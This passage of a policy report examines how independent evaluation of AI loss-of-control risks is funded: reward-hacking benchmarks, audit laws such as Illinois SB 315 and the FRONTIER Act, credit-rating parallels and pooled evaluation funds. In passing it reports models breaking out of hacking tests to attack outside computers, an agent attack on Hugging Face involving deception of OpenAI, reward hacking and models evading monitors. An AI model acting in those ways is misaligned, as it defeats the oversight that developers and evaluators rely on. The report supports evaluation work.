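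Incidents that happen by chance during hacking tests are a poor substitute for a designed experiment. Suppose a model breaks into outside computers in 3 of 1,000 test runs. That is 0.3% of runs, but if it could reach an outside computer in only 100 of them, it attacked at 3% of its opportunities. Testers who did not record the opportunities can't tell which figure to use. The tests also instruct the model to hack, and a model that ignores the boundary of a hacking exercise may behave quite differently when asked to organise a spreadsheet.

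If Irregular improves its security by closing every route from the test to the internet, nobody outside gets hurt, but a tester who looks only at the final score may no longer notice that the model tried to leave. A test for this behaviour would put a harmless imitation of an outside system within reach and count how often the model attacked it. The GPT-6 Astra card describes a similar test, in which OpenAI checked whether the model would decline to exploit a honeypot (bait planted by the testers) while it worked on difficult hacking problems. The same chapter covers unintended communication between agents, another feature of the Hugging Face attack.

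Commercial testers have also begun to measure such behaviour on purpose. On 1 December, Gray Swan, which grew by selling safeguard tests, launched a public tracker with 17 benchmarks. One is a propensity test that measures how often models engage in reward hacking. Five models from Anthropic and OpenAI had the lowest rates, between 0.7% and 9.5%.

Gray Swan itself paid for the tracker, so the benchmark does not show that clients are buying tests of reward hacking. Gray Swan may expect the publicity to attract such clients. Twelve of the 17 benchmarks, which it developed with the chip company Nvidia, concern risks to businesses, such as cybersecurity and data protection. Even when a commercial firm chooses its own subjects, most are close to what a corporate customer might buy.

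### Social impacts as a comparison

Other risks besides loss of control lack an obvious paying client. A customer has little reason to pay for a study of a model's carbon emissions or of the working conditions of the people who filter its training data. If clients' money determines coverage, we would expect outside evaluators to neglect these subjects too.

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) examined 186 reports developers released with their models and 248 later sources, 211 of which came entirely from outsiders. They scored each report on seven subjects, from 0 (no mention) to 3 (enough detail to understand and interpret the result). They excluded joint work with AISI, METR and Apollo because it concerned other risks, such as biological weapons. They also interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models.

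Developers' reports scored 0.77 on average, and outsiders' evaluations scored 2.64. Part of that gap probably comes from the way the researchers found their sources. They searched for outside papers on each subject and kept only peer-reviewed ones, so a paper on bias was likely to describe its bias test in detail. A developer's general report got a zero for every subject it left out. The scores also measure the detail of the reporting, not the quality of the tests. Still, the differences between subjects are informative:

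| Subject | Developer's commercial reason to test | What outsiders need | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful or otherwise sensitive content | Strong, because business customers fear embarrassment | Use of the model | The most consistent from developers and outsiders |
| Bias | Weaker | Use of the model | Declining from developers, detailed from outsiders |
| Environmental costs | Weak | The developer's data on computing and energy | Declining from developers, limited from outsiders |
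| Working conditions of data workers and moderators | Weak | The developer's employment records | Almost none from anyone |

Developers behave much as the common claim would predict. One interviewee said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said that businesses worry about toxic output because it is part of corporate risk management, whereas bias has less effect on their reputation. Environmental reporting fell significantly after the third quarter of 2023. Developers had published those figures before, so the difficulty of measuring them can't fully explain why they stopped.

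Outside evaluators studied bias in detail, although no developer had an obvious reason to hire them, because a university researcher can test for it with an ordinary user's access. But they produced almost nothing on moderators' working conditions, which only 8% of the developers' reports (15 of 186) mentioned. Reuel and colleagues attribute the lack of outside work on this topic partly to weak methods and partly to outsiders' dependence on what developers disclose.

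Developers that neglect one kind of risk don't necessarily neglect others, either. Google has the most gaps in the table of safety evaluators, but it averaged 1.30 in one comparison of social-impact reports, the highest of the 16 developers. OpenAI averaged 0.74 and Anthropic 0.51. A developer that involves many outsiders in testing for scheming may still tell the public little about bias or energy use. These scores cover reports collected up to October 2025, and the companies may have changed since then.

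Much of the evidence about scheming is in the developer's own records, as it is for moderators' working conditions and less so for bias. METR and Apollo have obtained some of that evidence by negotiation. Without such an agreement, even a well-funded university team could run scenarios on public models but could not find out how the developer trained them or what the models did inside the company.

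## Audit mandates and pooled funds

A law can make developers pay for tests that none of them would choose to buy, either by requiring them to hire an auditor or by charging them a fee that someone else uses to hire one. Whether either method funds loss-of-control evaluation depends on who pays, who picks the evaluator and who decides which risks the evaluator must examine.

### Laws, bills and the White House accord

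In July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of large AI developers. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. From 2028, each must hire an auditor every year. California and New York have similar laws on developers' safety plans, but according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), only Illinois requires the audit.

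In September, California passed SB 813, which will give some evaluators official status without requiring anyone to hire them. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", evaluators with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. These organizations may charge the companies they assess at market rates, but the fee can't depend on the result. A company might still buy an audit, because the law makes the audit relevant evidence if someone sues over harm from the company's AI. But SB 813 lists no specific risks, so a developer could have its misuse filters assessed without having its models tested for scheming.

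The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would go further than Illinois's law. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a federally licensed evaluator, which would report on them at least every six months. Developers above a lower threshold would need only a yearly audit much like Illinois's. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed the bill still in committee in September. The bill would override state audit laws, including Illinois's, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). An earlier federal draft drew industry complaints about an "aggressive auditing regime", quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

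The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models defines loss of control and, according to Tech Policy Press, sets out when a developer needs an independent assessment. The White House accord, which President Trump, OpenAI and five other technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, is much looser. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026).

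| Rule | Who pays | Who picks the evaluator | Who sets the risks | Names loss of control? | What the evaluator does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Developer | Legislature sets categories, developer sets thresholds | Yes | Checks compliance |
| California SB 813 | Any company that volunteers | That company | Company and evaluator | No | Assesses risks by its own methods |
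| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Developer | Developer | Congress sets categories, developer sets thresholds | Yes | Checks compliance |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Developer | Developer, from a licensed list | Congress and the Commerce Department | Yes | Judges whether protections are adequate |
| EU code of practice | Presumably the developer | Presumably the developer | The code | Yes | Independent assessment in set circumstances |
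| White House accord | Presumably the company | Presumably the company | Not found | Not found | External audit |

Illinois defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The definition applies only if the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commits a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evades the control of its developer or user.

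Only the help with weapons is plainly misuse. If a criminal directed a cyberattack and used the model as an assistant, the attack would probably not meet the Illinois definition. The FRONTIER Act uses nearly the same definition but adds help with cyber weapons. Legislators therefore give loss of control more prominence than commercial testing firms do.

### Compliance audits and model tests

A law can name a risk without ensuring that anyone tests for it. Illinois requires each developer to publish a framework describing how it assesses catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used inside the company will evade oversight. An auditor then checks whether the developer has complied. The law firm Akerman interprets the audit as a check that developers follow their own stated protocols, and the law's text supports that interpretation.

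If a developer commits in its framework to running 20 scheming scenarios on every new model, the auditor has to find out whether the developer ran them and whether its internal controls worked. The law does not require the auditor to run another scenario or to judge whether those 20 could reveal scheming.

Such an audit could still create some demand for loss-of-control evaluation. If a developer promises in its framework to commission an outside scheming evaluation of each model, the auditor would report a failure to do so. But a developer that wants a clean audit has a reason to promise less. It writes the framework itself and can weaken it, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

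Under the FRONTIER Act, a licensed evaluator would judge whether a very large developer's protections are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The evaluation would cover models the developer uses only internally as well as those it releases.

The bill does not expressly require the evaluator to test a model. However, an applicant for a licence must submit its proposed benchmarks and methods, and the developer must give the evaluator access to staff and systems as well as documents. The bill's sponsors evidently expect some testing. Without trying to fool the monitors, an evaluator would find it hard to judge whether they could catch a misbehaving model.

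### The credit-rating failure

Illinois, California and the FRONTIER Act all let the developer choose its evaluator. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, a November 2026 paper by Uma Kalkar and colleagues, compares this arrangement with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

Banks paid rating agencies to judge how risky their securities were. The government had designated these agencies, much as California will designate AI evaluators. A bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another, so a strict agency risked losing business. Agencies gave top ratings to securities backed by risky mortgages, and investors relied on those ratings. When the housing market collapsed, the securities lost their value.

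The episode shows that government approval of evaluators is weak protection if clients can shop among them for a favourable result, though it is not evidence that AI evaluators already inflate their findings. The banks wanted top ratings because investors relied on them, whereas a developer can usually release a model after an unfavourable evaluation. A mandate could give developers more reason to seek a lenient evaluator, because a bad report might then have legal consequences.

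The FRONTIER Act includes some defences against this. The evaluator would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not suppress it. The Commerce Department could order another assessment to check the first. An evaluator could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately controlled. But a developer could still start with the most lenient evaluator on the list, and the bill would protect that evaluator from lawsuits over a catastrophe except in cases of wilful misconduct.

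Other business between a developer and its auditor can also compromise an audit. According to Tech Policy Press, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing it, and ignored signs of fraud. Illinois forbids a developer and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other but doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether Accenture, which has a business group devoted to Claude, could audit Anthropic.

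### How a pooled fund would work

Anthropic has suggested a pooled fund as one long-term option. Developers would still pay for evaluation, but an independent body would choose the evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues explain in some detail how a compulsory fund might work.

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a developer's new model would try to evade its monitors. The developer has already paid an evaluation fee, because the law requires payment in advance. The fee depends on how much work its models create for evaluators. An administrator holds the money in a fund that neither developers nor evaluators help govern, and a public body approves the fund's budget and fees.

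The administrator divides the money among five accounts:

- ordinary evaluations
- a protected reserve for repeating evaluations, retesting and responding to incidents
- grants for shared methods, training and new evaluators
- public reporting
- administration and oversight

Neither the companies nor the original evaluator can veto spending from the reserve. Both might prefer to avoid a second opinion, since it could embarrass either of them.

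Evaluators then bid for the job. Each submits a plan stating the question, the version of the model, the methods and the evidence it needs. A committee first rejects bids that fall short on technical quality, security, expertise or staffing, then compares prices. If several evaluators qualify, the committee can hold a competition or rotate the work among them. The developer may object to an evaluator that has a documented conflict of interest or lacks a qualification, but it cannot choose a replacement.

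The chosen evaluator asks for the model's training records. If the developer refuses, an independent arbitrator makes a binding decision. If the evaluator still can't get the records, it can report that the evidence was insufficient, so a developer can't pass by withholding them.

The fund pays the evaluator at milestones. For a hypothetical $2 million job, the fund might pay $600,000 when the evaluator has collected its data, $800,000 when it delivers evidence that others can inspect, and $600,000 for the final report. To be paid, the evaluator must use certified staff and follow its approved plan. It receives the same $2 million whether it catches the model evading monitoring, finds nothing, or can't tell. It earns no bonus for finding more failures, which removes a reason to exaggerate.

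This design controls who evaluates the model, but lawmakers still decide which risks the money covers. A fund restricted to testing for weapons risks could not pay for scheming evaluations, no matter how independent its evaluators were.

A fund could be large by this field's standards. In 2025, Tech Policy Press proposed a voluntary fund that would charge companies 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. It estimated that each company would contribute $10 million to $50 million, so five companies would contribute $50 million to $250 million in total. Even $50 million would be enough to pay about 99 people, well over twice METR's reported staff, the highest salary METR advertises. Recruiting those people could be harder than paying them, as METR has found.

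### Precedents for industry fees

After the Enron scandal, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of American public companies. Public companies and securities brokers must fund the board through fees, and the Securities and Exchange Commission approves its budget. This shows that a law can make an industry pay for oversight without letting each company set the terms. But public companies still hire and pay their own auditors, so the board is no evidence that assigning auditors paid from a common fund would work.

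Drug-review fees come closer to paying for the judgement itself. Since 1992, pharmaceutical companies have paid fees that help fund the Food and Drug Administration's review of their clinical trials. A company can't sell a drug without approval, and it can't take its application to a more lenient American regulator. This shows that companies will pay for scrutiny when they need it to sell their products.

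A fee that works for a drug regulator may not work for a private evaluator that cannot block a release. Drug companies also generally run their own trials, and the regulator reviews the results. An AI fee closely modeled on this one might therefore fund reviews of a developer's scheming tests rather than new tests. Drug regulators can demand evidence that a testing procedure suits its purpose, and evaluators of scheming would often struggle to provide it.

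Voluntary funds have precedents too. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about the company's moderation decisions. Meta can't take that money back, but Kalkar and colleagues point out that the board still relies on Meta for further funding.

According to Tech Policy Press, German industrialists set up a common inspection service after a boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, and the service grew into the TÜV system. A boiler owner stood to lose the boiler and perhaps the building, but most of the harm from an escaped AI model might fall on strangers. The example is therefore better evidence that companies will pool money to prevent their own losses than that they will pool it to protect others.

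### Cheap audits and outdated rules

A developer that must buy an audit it doesn't want may look for the cheapest one the law accepts. If one evaluator charges $300,000 to review documents, another charges $2 million to attack the monitors, and the law accepts either report, many developers will choose the document review. Kalkar and colleagues worry that evaluation could become a checklist. Their fund would compare prices only among technically adequate bids, and would give weight to reviews of each evaluator's past work. That helps only if the technical standard is demanding. If a document review counts as technically adequate, its lower price still gives it an advantage.

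Rules can also fall behind the technology. Leading developers release a model about every two months on average, so a yearly audit would happen once for every six releases. To address this, the FRONTIER Act would require an evaluator to report within seven days of deciding that new information had invalidated an earlier favourable finding. An evaluator could also lose its licence if its methods became obsolete. The legal categories may stay relevant for longer, since "evading control" could describe methods that no model has yet tried.

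The reporting thresholds are a greater weakness. Illinois treats loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the attack on Hugging Face, which killed nobody, would probably not have qualified on that ground. It might have qualified on another ground if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get round its controls in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act makes loss of control reportable even if nobody is hurt, but it doesn't define "loss of control", and experts disagree about what the term means.

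### Methods that are not ready

It may be too early to certify that a model does not scheme. The FRONTIER Act would allow the government to license an evaluator only after finding that every element of the evaluator's plan is adequate to ensure acceptable protection against catastrophe. An honest specialist in scheming might be unable to promise that. If the government read the requirement very strictly, it could postpone the mandate indefinitely, because the duty to hire a licensed evaluator would start only once it has licensed one with available capacity. If it read the requirement loosely, it could give official approval to tests that don't work.

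Kalkar and colleagues propose starting with what evaluators can already verify and adding requirements as methods improve. Evaluators would have to disclose when no reliable method exists. This is sensible, but it could favour misuse testing for years, because a rule can fairly easily require a developer to measure how often known jailbreaks defeat a filter but can't yet specify a test that reliably rules out scheming. Money would then go first to tests that developers already buy.

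The methods grants could counter this if the fund reserved enough money for them. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) lists four ways to produce new tests: development by governments, government contractors, AI companies, or third parties funded by grants. Grants would pay for new methods without relying on developers, who each have an incentive to wait for a rival to pay. An audit mandate alone would leave that incentive in place.

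### Capture of the fund

Companies can influence an evaluator without paying it directly. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) examines 12 African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by government AI safety institutes. In one exercise, Kenya's institute designed tasks about fraud and impersonation, but Singapore and Britain led the testing, and no record shows that Kenya ran the models. Across the African projects, evaluators who designed their own tests without controlling the necessary computing, data, funding and model access were at most partly independent.

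A pooled fund would give evaluators more secure funding, but they would still depend on developers for access to the models. Binding arbitration would help if the arbitrators were independent. Kalkar and colleagues warn that there are few qualified evaluators and that they share many friends, colleagues and ideas with the developers. The fund would probably have to draw some of its committee members from the same small group. Even without corrupting any evaluators, developers could weaken the fund by lobbying lawmakers to lower the fee or narrow the list of risks.

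### Catastrophic and everyday risks

Kalkar and colleagues also object that the current laws and bills focus too much on catastrophes. They cite a draft bill that Anthropic offered to Congress, under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent danger from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. They argue that such thresholds let developers set the agenda and push aside harms that are already common.

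They would judge each use of a model separately. A model that screens job applicants might need an independent evaluation, even if the same model needs none when it drafts emails. Evaluators would need to understand recruitment as well as AI, and to get evidence from the employer as well as the developer. Two of the paper's authors organise a project that tests AI in real-world use, so they could benefit from a wider remit, but the gap is still real. A rejected applicant has no contract with the developer and may never learn that an AI made the mistake.

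A wider remit would also need more money. If a fund with $100 million a year spent half on everyday uses without raising its fees, it would have $50 million left for all catastrophic risks combined. Employers and schools could pay fees as well, and the paper proposes that companies adopting AI contribute as the system grows. But there are far more of these companies than frontier developers, and evaluating each important use separately could quickly occupy the few experts available.
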